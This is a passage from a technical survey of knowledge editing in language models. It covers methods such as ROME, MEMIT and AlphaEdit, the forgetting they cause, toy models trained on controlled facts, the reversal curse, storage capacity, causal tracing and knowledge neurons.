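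*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow decline followed by a sudden collapse over long runs of edits with both ROME and MEMIT, though the slow phase lasts much longer with MEMIT. Neither square-root nor linear growth of the shift would by itself produce a sudden collapse, but a model might fail suddenly once a steadily growing shift passed some threshold. Growth is linear when the shifts from separate edits line up, and nobody has shown that they usually do.

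### Directions with little variation

The overlap formula describes which inputs an edit affects. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, consider how much a given shift in the model's internal vectors matters. These vectors vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, so a shift that is negligible along one direction could be much larger than the normal variation along another.

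Their argument assumes that this unevenness is extreme, that each edit is small enough to approximate its effect with a straight line, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits. For each direction, numbered k, they define:

Rₖ = shift caused by the edit / typical size of the signal before the edit

The typical size of a signal is the square root of its average squared value over many inputs. If an edit shifts the signals along two directions by 0.01 each, and their typical sizes are 10 and 0.001, then R, the shift divided by the typical size, is 0.001 for the first direction and 10 for the second.

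In seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the ratio between the most and least variable directions, known as the condition number, ranged from about 4 million to 128 million. Ren and colleagues report that a single edit often pushes R above 1 in many directions.

But the condition number exaggerates how much of the space is unused, because it depends on the single quietest direction. By an estimate of how many directions the model uses, five of the seven layers used between 75% and 80% of their 4,096 dimensions, and the last two used 50% and 25%. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the quiet directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate there.

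Ren and colleagues also derive linear growth, but only for a worst case in which every edit pushes a quiet direction the same way. In practice, the quiet directions drift quickly as edits accumulate, which breaks the third assumption. They think this makes the damage worse than their formula predicts.

The link from large R to wrong answers is weaker. R correlated with edit success at −0.96 over a run of MEMIT edits and at −0.86 for ROME. Both quantities could get worse as the number of edits rises, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. AlphaEdit, a later method, showed no significant correlation. Ren and colleagues found broad damage from editing weights in their own tests, but they describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

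### A ceiling of thirteen edits

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives a much more specific limit of about 13 edits for Llama 2 7B. The derivation starts by counting the equations an edit must satisfy to leave every other fact unchanged, one for each of those facts. Each row of the table has only as many adjustable numbers as there are dimensions, and setting the edited fact to its new value uses up one of them. If the store holds more facts than there are dimensions, there are too many equations to satisfy at once.

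On this argument, even one perfectly local edit is impossible. The figure of 13 is the point at which the accumulated disturbance passes a chosen tolerance:

ceiling = τ√D / (cη(1 − 1/α))

D is the number of dimensions, 4,096, so its square root is 64. The tolerance τ is 0.1, the average size of an edit η is 0.87, and c, which sets the typical overlap between facts, is 1.10. The store is assumed to hold α = 2.1 facts per dimension. These values give a ceiling of 12.8. Tolerances from 0.05 to 0.15 would give ceilings from 6 to 19.

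The derivation also has a gap. Guo assumes that the overlaps are random and says that the variance of the total disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits. Variance is a squared quantity, so the disturbance itself should grow with the square root of the number of edits, but the formula treats it as growing linearly. With square-root growth and the same numbers, the ceiling would be about 85.

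Guo reports that the formula agrees well with experiments. It predicts limits of 4.7, 6.2, 9.1 and 12.8 edits for four models, and the observed limits were 5, 6, 9 and 13. But Guo chose the tolerance to match the point at which forgetting became measurable, so some of this agreement follows from that choice. The detailed results for Llama 2 7B show no sudden change near 13 edits. With ROME, the model retained 99.1% of 5,000 trivia facts after one edit, 90.8% after 10, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. The loss is roughly one percentage point per edit, which looks closer to linear than to square-root growth, although these results count forgotten facts and don't measure the size of the shifts.

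Reports of thousands of successful edits use looser criteria. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and reported success on 98.9% of them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that this test counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if it isn't the model's top answer. The score on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. These results don't contradict Guo's claim that edits cannot be perfectly local.

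They do count against 13 as a hard limit on useful editing. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with an improved method, and 73.2% succeeded under a test that required the new answer to be the most probable one. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 59.0 after 5,000 edits and 57.4 after 10,000. Its score on neighbouring facts, under an equally strict test, fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. How many edits a model can take therefore depends on the method and on how much damage to other facts is acceptable.

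### Projecting edits away from stored facts

AlphaEdit tries to prevent interference by restricting each edit to directions that no protected key uses. Suppose every protected key has the form (x, y, 0). An edit that acts only on the third number can't change the value returned for any of these keys, however large the edit is. The unused directions form the null space, and AlphaEdit uses a matrix P to remove every other component from the edit. P times any protected key is zero, so the store returns the same value for that key as before.

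In the example, the projection also limits which facts can be edited. A fact with the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) can be edited through its third number, but a fact with the key (1, 0, 0) can't be edited at all, because the projection removes its whole key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same limitation in real edits, which weaken when the edited key shares much of its direction with protected keys.

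Real models usually have no null space to use. Fang and colleagues protect a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and Liu and colleagues note that the keys of such a sample typically cover every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions below a small threshold as empty, so the protection is approximate and each edit leaks a little into the protected facts. Liu and colleagues found that this leakage grew over the course of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projection.

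AlphaEdit may work mainly because of a separate penalty that keeps each edit small, rather than because of its projection. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that the penalty mattered, while switching off the projection made little difference in most settings. At the default threshold, the projection removes only a few dozen directions and leaves most edits almost unchanged. When they lowered the threshold to protect more directions, the edits damaged neighbouring facts less, but far fewer edits succeeded.

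Later methods extend this protection. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space as edits accumulate. BetaEdit adds earlier edits to the protected set and restores an explicit penalty for disturbing old facts. Liu and colleagues' supporting theory assumes that the weight changes from different edits never oppose each other. They warn that this assumption can fail when several edits share a subject. The choice of key also matters greatly. When they read keys at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", protecting past edits no longer kept Llama 3 8B usable through 2,000 edits.

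Yu and colleagues apply projection to the model's internal vectors instead. They estimate the directions common to similarly worded sentences and remove them from each edit, which leaves the part specific to the new fact. The original weights stay frozen, and a small added module changes the vectors as the model runs. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the method scored 83.1% on neighbouring facts, compared with 67.3% for AlphaEdit, with almost the same success rate on the edits. MEMIT scored higher on neighbouring facts, at 88.3%, but succeeded on fewer edits. Because the module is outside the original weights, this result is evidence that one can control a model's answers separately, but it provides little evidence about whether the weights store the facts separately.

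Even an exact projection would protect only the keys in its sample, and only at the edited layers. Suresh and Hariharan found AlphaEdit stable up to 3,000 edits but worse after about 5,000. Projection can also block changes that an edit entails, along with side effects. If the sample contains a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in France, and that sentence has its own key, the method will preserve the old value for that key after an edit moves the tower to Rome.

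## Small models trained on facts the experimenters control

When an edit damages an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell why, because nobody knows everything the model learned or which other facts the edit should change. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a small world, writing out its facts as text and training a small model on that text alone. They then know every fact in the training data and can work out what should follow from an edit.

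### Facts arranged in rings

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* uses a world of 2,048 numbered entities. The experimenters made three rings, each containing all the entities in its own random order. Each fact names the entity one to four steps before or after another in one of the rings. With three rings, four distances and two directions, there are 24 relations and 49,152 facts. Facts within a ring tightly constrain one another, but facts about one ring imply nothing about another. For example, if 7 comes one step after 6 in a ring, and 8 one step after 7, then 8 must come two steps after 6 in that ring.

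They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks around the rings and deliberately left out some facts. For example, the text might include the fact that 7 follows 6 but not that 6 precedes 7. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and did equally well on the facts it had to infer. Its internal vectors for the entities also formed a ring, in the right order.

The experimenters then edited single facts with ROME, the method that rewrites one key's value in an MLP table, starting with facts the model had got wrong. Correcting one error lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average, and the loss was about the same in all three rings. Two of the rings have no logical connection to the edit, so the losses there are side effects.

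Next they replaced correct facts with false ones. An edit's distance is the number of steps between the old answer and the new one. The table shows the average fall in recall, in percentage points, for a ring that the edit did not concern and that the method was not set to protect. PMET is another successor to ROME.

| Method | Correcting an error | False fact, distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 |
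|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

The newer methods do much less harm when they correct an error, but they still destroy most of the model's recall when the false answer is far from the true one. Interference could explain this pattern, because an edit disturbs other facts in proportion to the size of the change in value, and a more distant answer probably needs a larger change.

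Losses in the edited ring are harder to interpret. If an edit makes 3 the next entity after 1, it isn't clear where 2 should go, and changing that fact alone doesn't leave a complete ring.

To measure the damage inside the model, the experimenters compared the distances between the entities' internal vectors before and after an edit:

R = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

D is a table of the distances between every pair of entities, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose three entities lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart, and an edit changes the 5 to 6. R is then 1/√50, or about 0.14. For edits made with ROME, the average R was about 15 times as large for false facts at distance 4 as for those at distance 1. The experimenters call this distortion representation shattering.

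When the researchers corrected errors, R closely tracked the loss of accuracy, with a squared correlation of 0.905. They consider the evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved one. A large change to the weights could both move the vectors and spoil the answers, without the movement causing the wrong answers. R also counts harmless changes. If every distance doubled, R would be 1, even though the ring would have kept its shape.

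Llama 3 8B represents the months of the year as a ring. The experimenters used MEMIT, an editing method, to teach it 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. In separate runs, the false answers were one, two or three months too early. The further off the answers were, the more the ring deformed and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning test. Every run had the same number of edits, so the number of edits doesn't explain the differences between runs.

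The effect was much weaker for ordinary geography. The experimenters edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in another country, either the one nearest to the correct country in the model's internal space or the one furthest from it. The furthest country produced only about 1.15 times as much distortion as the nearest.

### A world with known probabilities

Hase and colleagues built their artificial world from Wikidata, with looser connections between facts. It has ten relations in five pairs, and in each pair one property affects the likely value of the other. For example, a person's school affects their probable occupation, and their birthplace their probable citizenship. Only about 20% of the facts depend on another fact in this way, so the model has to memorise the rest. The model had 83 million parameters and learned over 90% of 100,000 facts.

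The training text was deliberately noisy. It stated each fact ten times, and up to four of the ten sentences could give a wrong answer. A Bayesian model counted these sentences and turned the counts into probabilities. For a person's occupation, it considered every school the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation given school) × P(school)

Suppose Arthur Green has a 90% chance of having attended a school of architecture and a 10% chance of having attended a law school. If 70% of the architecture school's graduates and 5% of the law school's graduates become architects, the probability that he is an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 63.5%. If an edit raises the probability that he attended the law school to 95%, the same calculation gives 8.25%. An edited language model should lower its probability that he is an architect by a similar amount, even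 though the edit doesn't mention his occupation.

Hase and colleagues edited the network with a small adjustment to its MLPs, much like ROME's, and every edit succeeded on the sentence it targeted. But where the edit should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same person, the model answered correctly in only 1% of cases, compared with 97% before the edit. One edit changed the school of a woman named Grace Stone Coates. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer didn't change accordingly. When asked whether it was true or false that she had attended the new school, the model still didn't answer "true".

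The average gap between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones on these second questions rose from 0.34 before the edits to 0.59 after. The model's probabilities were therefore already poor before the edits, although its top answers were nearly always right.

In the same cases, accuracy on facts about other people fell from 91% to 90% for the edited relation and stayed at 98% for the related one. When Hase and colleagues instead corrected facts that the model had failed to learn in training, accuracy on other people's facts rose by about two points.

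Correcting one error with ROME spoiled about a fifth of the ring model's recall. In the Wikidata world, a correction did almost no damage, and the main failure was that too little changed. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Network size may matter, since the ring model had only 24 numbers in each running vector, while Hase and colleagues' model had 512, which leaves more room for directions that barely overlap. The structure of the facts may also matter, because every fact in a ring is tied to many others.

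In both cases, the experimenters chose that structure. Few real facts determine each other as strictly as positions in a ring, and real facts may well be less connected. The ring experiments therefore show that correcting one fact can damage many unrelated ones, but not how often this happens in a model trained on ordinary text. Hase and colleagues note that their model was too small to have basic logical skills, and that edits to a larger model might have better consequences.

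### Memorised facts that a model can't retrieve

Both experiments start from a model that can already answer questions about its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) examined how a model gains that ability in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of studies of small models. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a transformer from scratch on six-sentence biographies of these people, then trained it further to answer questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. The model therefore could not have seen the test questions before, which is hard to ensure for a model trained on the internet.

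When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model trained for longer did no better. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography per person, the classifier could hardly identify the employer until the word just before it. The model seemed to have learned something like "the person born on this date, who studied this subject at this university, works at Meta", with no direct link from the name to the employer. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifiers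 could read all six attributes almost as soon as the name appeared.

This is a difficulty for the content claim. Both models had memorised the employer's name and could reproduce it in the right place, but only one had anything like the triple (Anya Forger, employer, Meta). So we can't list what a model knows by listing what it was trained on, even if it memorised every word.

How a model stores facts about one person also depends on its training data about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some of the people, whom they called celebrities. The model then became much better at answering questions about the others, who still had one biography each. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training had a similar effect, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even with single biographies.

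Retrieval can also fail for part of a fact. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a model may give a person's full birth date correctly but fail when asked only for the year. The training text always put the month and day first, and the model seemed to need to produce them before it could produce the year. With one training set, it could also name a person's employer and then the city where they worked, but it did much worse when asked for the city first.

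### Looking up a fact in reverse

A database can use the triple (Anya Forger, born on, October 2, 1996) to find either Anya's birthday or the person born on that day. When trained on biographies that began with the name, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could find only the birthday. Their accuracy at naming the person was near zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. They could name the person only if the training text put some attributes before the name.

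Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then prompted the models with the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

A reversed sentence is a fair test only if it follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that it does not always follow. For example, "Anya is a lawyer" does not imply that "the lawyer" is Anya. The celebrity descriptions avoid this problem because each fits only one person.

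Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative models can't look facts up in reverse, but later work has found several ways around this. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their original order, and greatly improved reverse lookup. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with ordinary left-to-right models after only adding to their training data.

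These remedies may not join the two directions into one stored fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained small models on a world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The models saw most facts in both directions but 200 only forwards. When asked about those 200 in reverse, models given ordinary training got almost none right. Two methods that hide words and make the model fill them in using the text on both sides raised accuracy to 100% and 99.5%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

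Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the successful models' internal vectors and found that those for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the step from one fact's vector to another led to the fact's reverse or to some other fact. The models therefore seem to have learned two entries, one for each direction. But the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two may still be linked in a more complicated way. If there are two entries, editing one may leave the other unchanged.

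The ring model is an exception. It inferred missing reverse facts almost perfectly with ordinary training, probably because in a ring the answer also follows from other facts. A model that has never read what comes one step before 8 can go back two steps to 6 and then forward one step to 7. Facts about celebrities can't be worked out from other facts in this way. Whether a model can use a fact in reverse may therefore depend on how closely the fact is connected to others, as well as on how the model is trained.

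### Bits per parameter

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store. They counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A university chosen at random from 300 is worth log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and one person's attributes together are worth 47.6. The employer's city adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. In outline, the measure is:

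bits stored = bits needed to write out the facts − bits of uncertainty left in the model's answers

They also counted the bits needed for the names. Across models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the maximum was about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits.

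This steady rate is measured only from the model's answers, so it can't show how the weights produce them or whether each fact has its own small share of the weights. Suppose a memory uses two cells to store the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The first cell holds the first answer, and the second records whether the two answers are the same. The memory holds two bits, and anyone can recover both facts from it, but flipping the first cell changes both answers.

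Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that storage is spread out. Removing every MLP made almost no difference to capacity when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, though it cut capacity by more than a third at 100 appearances. So a small model can keep its facts entirely outside the MLPs, the part that ROME and MEMIT edit. Rounding each parameter to eight bits also made almost no difference to capacity. The models therefore stored two bits of knowledge per parameter out of a possible eight, and Allen-Zhu and Li infer that they pack knowledge very compactly across all their layers.

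Storing some facts also leaves less room for others. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, making seven-eighths of the training text junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

A count of facts can also greatly overstate how much a model has to store. The ring world has 49,152 facts, and each answer is one of 2,048 entities, or 11 bits, so listing the facts separately would take about 540,000 bits. But three orderings of the entities determine all the facts, and storing those takes only about 59,000 bits. The ring model has roughly 64,000 weights, based on its published dimensions. If a model that small also stores about two bits per weight, it has room for some 128,000 bits, which is enough for the three orderings but far too little for the list. It would have to store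 something closer to the entities' positions and work out the facts from them, so moving one entity would change many answers.

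## Tracing where a trained model computes a fact

Researchers look for where a trained model stores a particular fact by altering the model's activations while it recalls the fact and observing how its answer changes.

"Localization" has three meanings in this research. It can mean finding a part of the model that stores a fact, a part that causes the model to recall it, or a part where an edit is enough to change it. These can be different places. For example, an edit could change the model's answer by altering a part that carries the fact to the output, while leaving the stored fact intact. Most experiments test which parts cause recall or where edits work, rather than where the fact is stored.

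### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that cause recall with a method called causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial codes for "The Space Needle", so the model loses most of its information about the subject.
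3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the vector saved from the clean run. The model then continues from there.

The effect of that vector is:

effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

In a published trace of a similar prompt, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, and that vector would carry much of what the model needs for the answer. Repeating the restoration separately for each token and layer shows where such vectors are.

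Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. On average, noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt, in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model reads its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points on average. MLPs seemed to matter most at the subject token. Restoring only their contributions raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

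The researchers then restored a vector in an early layer but forced the MLPs to keep their corrupted outputs at that token, and the restored vector lost its effect. Forcing attention to keep its corrupted outputs did not have this result. This is good evidence that recall depends on how the MLPs process the subject, and it led to the lookup hypothesis behind ROME.

However, these experiments did not tie any fact to a single MLP. Restoring one MLP's output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored the MLP outputs in ten consecutive layers of the model's 48 at a time. They infer that the information builds up across layers and conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

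The important token also varies. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" did not. When it named the place where Madame de Montesson died, "Madame" was the decisive word. The model may have been guessing from a French title instead of recalling anything about her.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The peak at the subject was weaker there, which suggests that these models spread recall more widely. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several families of left-to-right models and found that in those based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the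 MLPs did.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose which layer ROME should edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether traces are a good guide. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

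score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

The strength of a fact's trace at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the traces raised this only to 94.8%. ROME and MEMIT make their edits in layers 4 to 9, and edits in that range worked even though many facts had their strongest traces outside it.

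One reason for caution is that ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the traces to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they measured whether edits carried over to reworded prompts or damaged neighbouring facts. They then tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Traces explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of these combinations. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a goal that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

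They suggest that information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what the model adds at others. Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

Other work also suggests that a successful intervention is weak evidence of where a model computes a fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing a model's activations along a chosen direction can alter its answer by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers could then mistake that direction for the one the model normally uses. The paper connects this effect to edits like ROME's and suggests it as an explanation for why tracing and editing disagree. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the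 best possible edit at each location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model.

### Knowledge neurons

Before causal tracing, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had looked for facts in much smaller parts of a model. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each MLP neuron at the gap, they raised its activity in twenty steps from zero to its normal level. At each step they measured how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to a small change in that activity. The neuron's score is:

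score = normal activity × average sensitivity over the steps

This is approximately the probability that the model would lose if someone switched off that neuron alone.

A neuron may score highly because of a prompt's wording more than because of the fact. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several wordings of each fact. For each wording they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the top score, then kept only those shared by most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required overlap between wordings until the average fell between two and five.

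Switching off these "knowledge neurons" lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Two facts with different relations had almost no neurons in common. When the researchers rewrote the weights attached to a fact's neurons, the new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never worked. But since the right answer keeps about 71% of its probability without these neurons, they can't be the only place the fact is stored.

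Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, along with "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect both the grammatical rule and which words occur together. The grammar neurons were in the same layers as the neurons for facts, and the method narrowed them down to a similar degree.

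Switching off the grammar neurons changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns in how words appear, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge, but this goes further than their results. A method that finds influential neurons should find some for any behaviour, including grammar. Its success with grammar therefore shows that finding a few influential neurons isn't enough to establish that a model stores a fact in them, but not that the neurons it finds for facts are unrelated to facts. Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammatical examples and could no longer distinguish the early site from the late one, which was also true of many facts.

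A small replication raises a more direct doubt. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that largely the same neurons scored high on nearly all of twenty factual prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Switching off the twenty highest-scoring neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by eight points. The paper attributes this rise to the neurons pushing the model towards common function words. The rise is hard to reconcile with the definition of the score, which implies that switching off any one high-scoring neuron should lower the probability. The neurons may behave differently as a group, and twenty prompts are very few.

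The best recent evidence for meaningful single neurons concerns neurons that respond to subjects rather than to individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, each of which responds to one person or thing. Reversing the sign of such a neuron's activity made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but left its recall for other entities close to normal. Activating a single cell was often enough to make the model recall facts about its entity. However, reversing a neuron can add misleading information as well as remove information. Even if the cells work as described, each affects many facts about one subject, so it can't be the separate location of any one of them.

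### Different wordings of one fact

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact have its true knowledge neurons in common. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by finding the neurons for each wording separately and calculating:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings point to neurons A and B, B and C, and D and E. Only one of the five neurons, B, appears more than once, so the consistency is 1/5, or 0.2.

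The researchers scored neurons in three ways and classed a fact as inconsistent if its consistency fell below a threshold. Under all three methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the threshold, but consistency was low even for the facts classed as consistent. In Llama 3 8B, those facts averaged between 0.16 and 0.19, so more than four-fifths of the neurons found for them appeared for only one wording.

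To check whether this simply reflected unreliable scoring methods, Chen and colleagues erased the weights attached to the neurons found for one wording and tested the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts in Llama 3 8B, but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. The two groups scored about the same on the original wording, so a general failure to find influential neurons doesn't explain the difference.

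Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, compared with 5% when the researchers erased the neurons for one wording.

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to particular questions rather than to facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use. When they weakened the strongest attention links for a question, that question's neurons became less active, while the activity of neurons for other wordings hardly changed. The small sets of parts that Elhelo and colleagues found for each question format are consistent with this proposal.

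The effect of an edit to the weights can also depend on wording. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The two terms can have different keys, so an edit made for one may not affect the other.

### Recall as a sum

Even for a single wording, several parts of a model may contribute to the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the running vector, so the researchers could estimate how much each one directly raised or lowered the score of every possible next word. They found four kinds of contribution:

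- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and add facts about it, such as Italy and Rome, largely regardless of the question.
- Relation heads read from "country" and favour many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both and do both jobs.
- MLPs favour many answers of the right type.

Suppose a subject head adds 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and a relation head adds 2 each to Italy and Spain. Neither head scores Italy above its other candidate, but together they give Italy 4 points and Rome and Spain 2 each. This also explains why a subject head still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

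Chughtai and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects. The model's performance didn't fall on average, which supports their view that these heads ignore the subject. Early evidence suggests this is less true of larger models.

These results mean that no single head needs to store the triple (Colosseum, country, Italy). Many facts depend on the same heads, so removing a relation head for countries would affect questions about every landmark. But Chughtai and colleagues studied how a model uses information about a subject after earlier layers have retrieved it. The link between the Colosseum and Italy could still be stored compactly in those earlier layers.

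### Computation paths

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined this earlier stage. They asked which layers must process a subject before the model can give the right answer, such as "German" for the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, using only facts that the model already got right.

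Their first operation, lock, finds where the necessary processing of the name ends. The researchers take the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into every later layer, so the model can't process the name any further. If the model still outputs "German", it didn't need to process the name in those later layers. The earliest layer that passes this test is the end of the path. On average, this was layer 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, which fits earlier evidence that models retrieve facts about a subject in their early to middle layers.

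The second operation, isolate, finds which layers before that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers choose a few layers to process Merkel's name. The first receives the initial code for the name, and each of the others receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The layers in between receive the activations for Gates. If the model still outputs "German", the layers in between weren't necessary for processing Merkel's name.

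To build a path, they skip as many layers as possible at each step. In their example, the model answers "English" if they jump from the initial code to layer 5, but "German" if they jump to layer 4. They therefore add layer 4 to the path and continue the search from its output, which leads them to add layer 8 next. The resulting path is "minimal" in the sense that every layer in it is necessary, although a shorter path may exist.

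Allowing the search to continue to the end of the model often produced a second path that also gave the right answer:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
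| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

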